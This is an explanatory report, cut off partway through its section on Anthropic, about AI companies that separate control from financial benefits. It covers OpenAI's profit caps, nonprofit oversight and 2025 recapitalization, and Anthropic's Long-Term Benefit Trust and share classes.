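# Builders keep control of AI, everyone shares the gains: how such schemes work and whether the promises hold

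## What does it mean to separate control of AI from its benefits?

A few companies build the most advanced AI systems. Several proposals for governing those companies would let the builders, or trustees they set up, keep control of the technology while promising part of the income to a much larger group of people, sometimes all of humanity. In this report, a hybrid scheme is any arrangement of this kind.

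The two best-known cases are the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is still headed by one. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Most of Anthropic's board answers to a trust, and in October 2026 the company committed about a twentieth of its shares to public purposes. Outside the companies, researchers have drafted the Windfall Clause, a contract under which an AI company would give away part of any enormous profit, and politicians have called for public funds that would hold AI shares and pay a dividend.

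### What an owner owns

An ordinary share in a company gives its owner control rights and income rights. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, including electing directors, releasing models and changing the charter (the company's founding document). Income rights are a claim on the profits or on the value of the shares.

Company law ties control and benefits together by default. As Anthropic explained when it announced its trust, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Directors often receive part of their pay in shares, so they too have reason to want the share price to rise. The board picks the chief executive, who hires everyone else. The people with a claim on the profits are therefore at the top of the chain of authority that decides whether to release a model.

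There is some sense in this. Whoever pays for a bad decision has a reason to avoid it. The trouble starts when the cost lands on somebody else, which economists call an externality. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over what it does to them, but a person downwind of a factory has no contract to renegotiate. Anthropic's argument for changing its own governance was that the larger such effects are, the worse ordinary stockholder control serves outsiders, and that AI's effects may be larger than any before. (That is an argument about control only. One could accept all of it and still think that the stockholders should keep every dollar.)

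Some companies already separate control from financial benefits. A non-voting share pays its holder like any other share but gives no say in who runs the company. Founders who want to raise money without giving up control have long sold shares with few or no votes, and the practice is spreading. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

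A charity separates control from benefits more fully than a company whose founders hold special shares, since those founders usually keep much of the income along with the votes. The trustees of a charitable hospital decide which wards to open and whom to hire, but they may not take any of its income. The patients benefit but have no vote. AI companies have borrowed from both models.

### The legal forms

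A nonprofit is an organisation without owners. It must put any surplus towards its stated purpose and cannot hand it to directors or members. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, which is why OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with those of California and Delaware before it reorganised in 2025. A nonprofit can also own shares in an ordinary business, and its control over that business need not match the size of its stake. After the reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the head of OpenAI, had 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint every director, while Microsoft had roughly 27% and no right to appoint any.

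A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic both take this form. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The form protects directors who reject a profitable but harmful course, but it does much less to make them reject it, because the public cannot elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic gave this weakness as its reason for adding a trust.

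In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees cheat them. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, is a purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the trust as the company's lawyers, describes how it works. The company chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose their successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue, someone else must be able to enforce the terms. The trust agreement gives that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but not to the general public, even though the trust's purpose mentions humanity.

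Share classes let one company issue several kinds of stock with different rights. Anthropic's prospectus is about as thorough an example as exists:

- Class A, which the public can buy, carries one vote a share and a full claim on income.
- Class N, which business partners such as Amazon and Google hold, has the same claim on income and no vote except where the law insists on one.
- Class F is a single share belonging to the founders' company, with 50.1% of the general vote and no income.
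- Class T belongs to the trust, elects a majority of the board and has no income either.

A fifth class gives employees a vote on a few matters but no money. Class T still had a very small financial claim when Morley and his co-drafters first described it, but by the time of the prospectus Anthropic had finished separating voting rights from financial rights.

A company's fully diluted share count includes the shares it has issued and all those it has promised through employee options, loans that convert into stock, and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Suppose a company has issued 10,000 shares and a public fund holds 500 of them, or 5%. If the company has promised another 2,500, the fund's stake on the fully diluted count is 500 out of 12,500, or 4%, and it would need 625 shares to hold 5%. A pledge of "5% of the company" is therefore incomplete unless the count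 is specified. New stock reduces each existing share's portion of the income, but special control rights can be protected from dilution. Lichtenberg notes, for example, that new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote.

### Two claims on the gains

Once income can go to people other than those in control, somebody has to say who should get it. Two premises compete.

The contribution claim is that those who built or financed AI should get more because they contributed more. Engineers put in work, and investors risked their money. On this view, unequal shares are fair as long as they reflect what each party contributed.

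The equal claim is that every person has a right to the same share, whatever they contributed. An AI company's chief scientist would be entitled to as much as a farmer who has never used a computer.

Political arguments often combine the two claims. When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to take half the stock of the largest AI companies for the public, his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* traced AI to "the collective knowledge of humanity", which is a contribution claim with everyone as the contributor. Neither claim, as stated, establishes who should make decisions.

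### Who holds what

Control of AI can be held by any of three groups, and the income from it can go to any of them. The first is contributors, meaning founders, employees and investors. The second is fiduciaries, such as trustees and nonprofit directors, who are legally required to act for a purpose or for other people rather than themselves. The third is the whole public, which can act through a government or receive money as individuals.

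| | Control | Income |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributors** | Owners of a company under the Windfall Clause; Anthropic's founders, in part | Investors and staff, in every scheme |
| **Fiduciaries** | OpenAI's nonprofit; Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's nonprofit; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (loosely); the Windfall Clause's distributor |
| **Whole public** | A public fund that votes its shares | A public fund that pays dividends |

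A nonprofit's directors control OpenAI, and the company's income goes partly to contributors and partly to that nonprofit. Until 2025 the nonprofit was due everything above a cap on investors' profits, and it now holds ordinary shares. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. Nearly all of Anthropic's income belongs to shareholders, and a fund for public purposes holds about 5% of the stock. The Windfall Clause leaves control with a company's existing owners and sends part of the profit to a distributor, but only in a year when that profit reaches a substantial fraction of the world's output. A public wealth fund gives the public income, but gives it control only if the fund's shares carry votes and the fund may use them.

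Most of the money promised to humanity is therefore in the middle row. People in the bottom row have a claim to a payment, while those a foundation exists to benefit can only hope for a grant, which its directors weigh against every other use of the money. Anthropic's fund fits the middle row only loosely, because it is a company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions payments to "specific populations" as something the fund might explore, alongside large gifts to nonprofits.

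Sanders's bill would give the public both the votes and the money. It therefore fills both cells of the bottom row and falls outside the definition of a hybrid scheme, but it is still useful as a comparison.

### Shared profits and shared governance

AI companies like to say that they are "democratising" AI, and the word hides the difference between the two columns. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four things that people mean by it:

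- Democratising use means making AI tools easy for many people to get and operate.
- Democratising development means helping more people design and build AI systems, for instance by publishing a model so that anyone can modify it.
- Democratising profits means spreading the value that accrues to the organisations that build and control AI.
- Democratising governance means spreading influence over the decisions themselves, including whether to build a system at all and who may use it. The tools here are referendums, public hearings and citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly chosen group hears experts and then makes recommendations.

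These goals can conflict. If the public is consulted and wants access to a dangerous model restricted, democratic governance leads to less democratic use and development. People can also benefit from a model without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to discover poisons. A few licensed operators could run it securely while the medicines went to anyone who needed them. This is close to the best case for a hybrid scheme, in which few people have control and many benefit, because the risk of misuse is a good reason to limit control.

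The example leaves out who picked the operators and who can dismiss them. A company could pay everyone an equal dividend without consulting them about what it builds next. Voters with full power over AI might also decide to leave the profits with the builders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has listed "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" as three separate things to be shared widely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people are paid for.) Sanders was pointing to the gap between benefits and governance when he said he wanted to go further than Altman. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no".

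Seger and colleagues rank governance first of the four, because they think spreading use, development or profits is good only where the people affected would want it. Someone who believes everyone has an equal claim to AI's gains has reason to reject that ranking for profits. If each person has a right to a share, a majority that votes the share away wrongs the minority, even if the vote is fair.

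### How the idea arose

- **2018.** OpenAI, a nonprofit since 2015, publishes a charter committing it to AGI that benefits all of humanity.
- **2019.** Needing more capital than donors would give, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* recounts, OpenAI creates a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and caps what investors can earn.
- **2020.** Researchers working with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford publish the Windfall Clause.
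- **2021.** Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* makes the case for taxing and redistributing AI wealth through the state. Anthropic writes an early version of its trust into its first investment documents.
- **2023.** Anthropic sets up the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- **October 2025.** OpenAI replaces the capped structure with a public benefit corporation, which the OpenAI Foundation controls.
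- **April 2026.** OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen. The same paper, The Decoder reports, concedes that the gains could otherwise concentrate in a few firms like OpenAI.
- **June 2026.** President Donald Trump talks of giving "pieces" of the AI industry to the American public, and Sanders introduces his bill.
- **October 2026.** Anthropic announces its Public Benefit Fund.
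- **November 2026.** Anthropic completes its sale of shares to the public, at $83 each according to Anthropic (2026), with the new share classes in force.

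## How did OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit oversight work, and what replaced them?

In March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 staff and expected to spend billions of dollars on computing. To raise the money, it created a for-profit arm, a partnership called OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could claim a share of the profits up to a limit. OpenAI has since removed the limit, but the nonprofit is still in control, at least on paper.

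### The 2019 structure

A limited partnership has a general partner, who manages the business, and limited partners, who put in money or work and have no part in managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner. As OpenAI (2019) explained when it announced the arrangement, the partnership's first duty was to OpenAI's charter. Every investor and employee signed a document accepting that this duty came before their own returns, even if it cost them their whole stake. (The paperwork opened with large purple boxes, so that nobody could miss the warning.)

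Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors and employees. An investor could therefore have a large claim on OpenAI's profits but no say in when the board paid it.

Each partner negotiated a cap in advance, as a multiple of the sum invested. For the first round of investors, who included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, the cap was 100 times. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. If that investor's total share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If the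 share came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing from that investment.

Hundredfold returns are rare even in venture capital, so the cap would not have affected an ordinary success. But OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff, in which case nearly all the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

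The nonprofit was also last in line to receive profits. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, early investors and employees would be paid first, up to their caps, then Microsoft would take its share, and the nonprofit would get what was left. Sacra, which researches private companies, drew on three sources for this, so the details deserve some caution. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI had set different caps for later investors and would not disclose Microsoft's. The Decoder noted that by 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits.

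The caps also changed over time. OpenAI had expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they were taking less risk. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, points out that OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor instead of using a formula. It also cites Altman's remark in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that favoured investors.

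Compounding makes that a big concession. A cap of 100 times becomes about 250 times after five years and about 620 times after ten, so the investor with $10 million could keep $6.2 billion after ten years instead of $1 billion. OpenAI had left itself room for such changes by warning in its 2019 announcement that the structure might need updating as the world changed. It promised only that its commitment to the mission would stay.

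### The board dismisses Altman

The nonprofit's directors used their power most visibly on 17 November 2023, when four of the six dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Their public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. They needed nobody's permission, since investors had no vote and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

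The resistance came from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, who had no formal say in the decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their holdings in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left.

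Altman was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. Altman rejoined the board some months later along with three new directors, NTD reported.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it made little difference, because the employees could leave whenever they liked and the nonprofit would then have controlled a company without staff. A more hopeful reading is that the directors explained themselves badly, and that a board that had publicly set out a serious safety concern might have kept more of the staff on its side. Nobody overruled the board, and Altman's supporters had to negotiate his return. But any later director considering dismissing a popular chief executive will remember how this attempt ended.

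### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024, news broke that Altman was planning to remove the nonprofit's control altogether. OpenAI made its public case in December. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI argued that it "must" restructure to raise the capital it needed, and that a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded and better able to pursue the mission. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the AI business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and spend the proceeds on charitable work.

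The nonprofit would thus have given up its control rights and kept only its income rights. A conventional charity might well have accepted that trade, but it was awkward for OpenAI, whose nonprofit was in charge specifically to make decisions about a dangerous technology. As a shareholder without control, it could not have stopped a release.

Two attorneys general stood in the way: Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it incorporated. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) put it. (Delaware has about a million inhabitants, and its voters elect the official who speaks here for eight billion people.)

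On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI has acknowledged making several changes because of talks with them. OpenAI still went ahead with removing the profit caps.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, an exchange of one set of claims on a company for another. Everyone with a capped or special claim on profits received ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The OpenAI Foundation received 26%, Microsoft 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation's stake was valued at $130 billion, which implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Shareholders' returns are no longer capped,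 and all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes when the shares rise.

Microsoft's new terms also affect OpenAI's other owners. Transformer reports that Microsoft will keep taking roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has built AGI. That money comes out before any profit is divided, so the foundation bears its share of the cost. Under the earlier deal, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring AGI itself. Microsoft now has access to the models through 2032, and OpenAI's declaration counts only if the panel agrees. Fortune (2025) reports that in return Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, although OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

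The foundation received a warrant on top of its shares. OpenAI describes it as giving the foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price is above that mark. A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of about 16.6% a year. There are a few things to notice about these terms:

- The trigger is the price of a share, and the value of the company is something else. When OpenAI sells new shares for cash its total value goes up, but each existing share is worth no more than before. A tenfold share price therefore means a company worth over $5 trillion, and more than that if OpenAI keeps issuing stock.
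- Only the price at the end counts. If the shares rise twentyfold by 2035 and fall back to nine times the starting price by 2040, the foundation gets nothing from the warrant.
- OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant provides, as Transformer pointed out when the deal closed.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both obtained commitments from OpenAI before deciding not to object to the deal. California's list is longer and appears in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The main terms from both states are as follows.

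- The foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors comes from special shares called Class N, and it can also remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh the stockholders' financial interests at all, which goes further than the balancing that an ordinary public benefit corporation requires.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
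- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and only observes at the company's. Within a year at least one more director had to serve on the foundation's board alone.
- OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell the company or its main assets, or to create new shares that vote on directors (with an exception for some shares connected with acquisitions).
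- The company must give the foundation free access to its models, research and staff where the foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

California also gets at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or any material cut in its Class N rights. The attorney general has no veto, so if Bonta or a successor objected, the next step would be to go to court. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute.

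The memorandum also leaves the foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares, which would end nonprofit control. The foundation's directors can therefore change the most important term, and nearly all of them also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

The foundation's income has much weaker protection. The memorandum's 28 paragraphs set no minimum for the foundation's stake or its spending, and ordinary sales of new stock are not on the list of decisions that need its approval. The attorneys general reviewed the financial terms once, at the time of the deal. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as an adviser, and California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. After that, the size of the stake held for humanity's benefit depends on how much stock OpenAI sells and to whom.

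Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within days. The conditions do improve on the old arrangement in one way, because a committee that delays a single model asks far less of the staff than a board that removes their chief executive. But no list of conditions can settle whether the committee would use that power against a commercially important release.

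### Capped profits or a quarter of everything

To compare what the nonprofit gave up with what it got, let *V* be all the value that OpenAI ever creates for everyone with a financial claim on it. Let *K* be the sum of all the caps, which is the most that everyone except the nonprofit could ever take.

Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *K*. With its stake, it gets 0.26*V*. The cap pays the nonprofit more when

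*V* − *K* > 0.26*V*, which means 0.74*V* > *K*, or *V* > *K*/0.74.

The caps were private agreements, so any figure for *K* is a guess. The table uses $1 trillion as an illustration and ignores taxes, dilution and the warrant. On these assumptions, the two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
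| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and the cap is much better if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders talked about. Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how likely that larger success is. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $0.5 trillion or $10 trillion, with a probability *p* of the higher figure. On average, the cap is then worth 9*p* trillion dollars to the nonprofit, and the stake is worth 0.13 + 2.47*p* trillion. On these made-up numbers, and with no allowance for how long the nonprofit would have to wait, the cap is worth more if OpenAI has more than about a 2% chance of reaching $10 trillion.

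The result depends heavily on *K*. If The Economist was right about the 20% annual increase and it applied to every cap, a *K* of $1 trillion would have become $6.2 trillion after ten years. OpenAI would then have had to be worth more than $8.4 trillion for the cap to be worth more to the nonprofit than the stake. In that case, the nonprofit had already lost a good part of its upside before the recapitalization, through the annual increase, which drew far less attention.

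The warrant gives the foundation back some of the upside, though its size is undisclosed. To match the cap in the table, the foundation would need to end up with 80% of the company at a value of $5 trillion, and 90% at $10 trillion. The foundation's tax filing lists rights to about $26.8 billion of OpenAI shares, presumably the warrant, next to $140.2 billion of shares that it already held at the end of 2025. So the accountants valued the rights at about a fifth of the stake.

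The change also affects investors' incentives. Once investors had reached their caps, they would have gained nothing from further profit, so they would have had little reason to push for a risky release to earn it. Investors and staff now receive 74 cents of every additional dollar of profit, with no cap.

### Was the price fair?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued shortly before the deal closed that the nonprofit was getting too little for its upside. As Transformer summarises his argument, the nonprofit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well and OpenAI is worth trillions, and a deal at fair market value would have left it with more than half of the shares. With the same illustrative *K*, even a 50% stake would pay the nonprofit less than the cap once OpenAI is worth over $2 trillion.

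OpenAI responds that the caps were holding down the value of what would be shared. Before the deal, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow along with the company. When the deal closed, Taylor (2025) added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a route to major resources "before AGI arrives". OpenAI also says that the shares and the warrant together position the foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

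The argument about timing is a good one. After nearly six years under the cap, the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. A claim on profits above a high limit pays nothing while a company is losing money and is hard to sell or borrow against, whereas shares are worth something today. If money for safety research or medicine does the most good in the years before AGI, a smaller sum now could be worth more to the mission than a much larger one later.

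The argument about capital is harder to judge, because it depends on what OpenAI would have been worth with the caps in place. Suppose OpenAI reaches $10 trillion without caps, so that the foundation's 26% is worth $2.6 trillion. With *K* at $1 trillion, a capped OpenAI would have given the nonprofit the same amount by reaching $3.6 trillion. In this example, removing the caps has to make the company nearly three times as valuable for the nonprofit to break even. That is possible if investors would otherwise have refused to pay for the computers. But the caps did not deter all investors. Microsoft alone had already put more than $13 billion into the capped structure.

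The nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but the same directors were also responsible for a business that badly wanted the caps removed. Transformer describes them as largely deferring to Altman, who reportedly took no shares in the new company. In an ordinary sale, different people represent the buyer and the seller, but in this deal the attorneys general were the only participants who were clearly outsiders.

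### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave $38 million in its first years and left the board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Capital Brief, he wanted the court to undo the conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and award more than $180 billion in damages. The Decoder (2026) puts the damages figure at $134 billion.

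OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a jury of nine took two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. The jurors found that he had known by 2021 about the conduct he complained of and had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

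The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He is partly right, because OpenAI won without any court deciding that a charity may do what it did. A successful appeal on the deadline could reopen that question. For now, the attorneys general's agreements are the closest thing to an official judgment on the conversion.

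### The position in December 2026

The two boards still have mostly the same members. At the time of the recapitalization the foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. In July 2026 the foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, would join both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its own board and safety committee. The foundation said he would only be an observer on the company's board. If nobody has left since, nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

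Christiano's appointment came about a month before the deadline for a second separate director, and it satisfies Delaware's condition. California's memorandum instead asks for a "current" director to serve only on the foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. The practical difference is small, and a safety specialist with no duties to the company is arguably a better check than a sitting director who gives up one of two seats.

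A director who sits on both boards owes separate duties to the charity and the company. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and the California memorandum requires annual training to keep the duties apart. The overlap certainly makes the two boards less likely to disagree, which is a drawback because the foundation's control would matter most when they do.

The foundation held 26% when the recapitalization closed, and every later sale of new stock reduces that stake. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI wants to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped in a larger round. Raising the full $20 billion on those terms would reduce a 26% stake to about 25.6%. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake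 ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes talks about giving the US government a share of the company, an idea close to the public wealth fund that OpenAI has proposed. If OpenAI issued new shares for this, and they made up 5% of the enlarged total, the foundation's 26% would become 24.7%. Either step would reduce the foundation's income but not its control, which comes from its Class N shares.

OpenAI has not yet listed on a stock exchange. In June 2026 it confidentially filed the registration document required for a listing, but it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September it ruled out listing that year, a decision that The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked to worries about the pace of AI development. EconoTimes now reports that the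 company expects to list in the first half of 2027.

A stock market listing would make it much easier for the foundation to sell shares to fund grants. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares and share rights at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Divided equally, the $167 billion would be about $20 for each person alive.

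The foundation still spends very little relative to its assets. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the harms AI may cause. Two months later, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. Its grants in 2025 totaled about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets.

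Spending has picked up since. In March 2026 Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Only part of that counts towards the $25 billion, because the rest is for work on jobs and community programmes. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the foundation's work on diseases, announced more than $100 million for Alzheimer's research at six institutions, which he called a first step in *AI for Alzheimer’s*. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it has also paid out the rest of an earlier $50 million fund for community groups and promised the fund another $50 million.

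At $1 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has committed. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which here would be over $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has no such minimum because it does not count as a private foundation. But it has had substantial money for barely a year, it began with almost no staff, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in bulk. Once it can sell its shares, it can afford the commitment, because $25 billion is 2% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

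The foundation's directors choose who benefits from its spending. Its charitable purpose covers all of humanity, and medical research may eventually help people everywhere, but the 208 community organisations that shared its first $40.5 million were all in the United States.

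## Who controls Anthropic, and what has it promised to give away?

OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and owns a large block of its shares, while Anthropic divides those roles between two bodies. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board but has no claim on the profits, and its Public Benefit Fund holds shares worth about $70 billion but has no say in how the company is run. On most matters outside the trust's authority, Anthropic's seven co-founders have more votes than all the other stockholders combined.

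### The trust's original terms

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, at the end of a fundraising round. It amended its charter to add a new class of stock, Class T, and issued all of it to the trust. The stock gave the trust the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number would grow over time and as the company raised more money, and within four years the trust would elect a majority regardless of how much the company had raised.

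Anthropic went slowly for two reasons. The trust was an experiment, and the company wanted to be able to correct it. Anthropic also thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more once the company's effects on society grow. In the same round, investors got their own board seat to keep their perspective on the board "into the future".

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as Anthropic. The trustees must use their powers to make the company balance its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic expected them to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure executives had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

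Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing:

- Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, the chief executive of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, the chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center
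- Zach Robinson, the interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US

Trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors. (Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he has helped to oversee both companies.)

Trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. Trustees would therefore gain nothing financially if Anthropic released a profitable but risky model early.

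The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) gives two examples from the charter in force that October: giving a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act, but they have to act through the directors they elect. The trust can block important decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal. Under the charter terms loops describes, it can do so only if those directors vote the way the trustees want.

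### Seven seats

Shortly before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic's common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, to two of the seven board seats. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty.

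The trust kept its four board seats after the listing, but the founders can now choose the other three directors. Under the terms in Anthropic's last amended prospectus, the founders have 50.1% of the vote for every director the trust does not elect. The listing also ended the seat that only investors could fill, which was meant to represent them "into the future" and lasted a little over three years.

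Employees have some influence too. A staff vote can fill one of the trust's four board seats, leaving the trustees to pick only three of the seven directors on their own. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their voting shares, known as Class E, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

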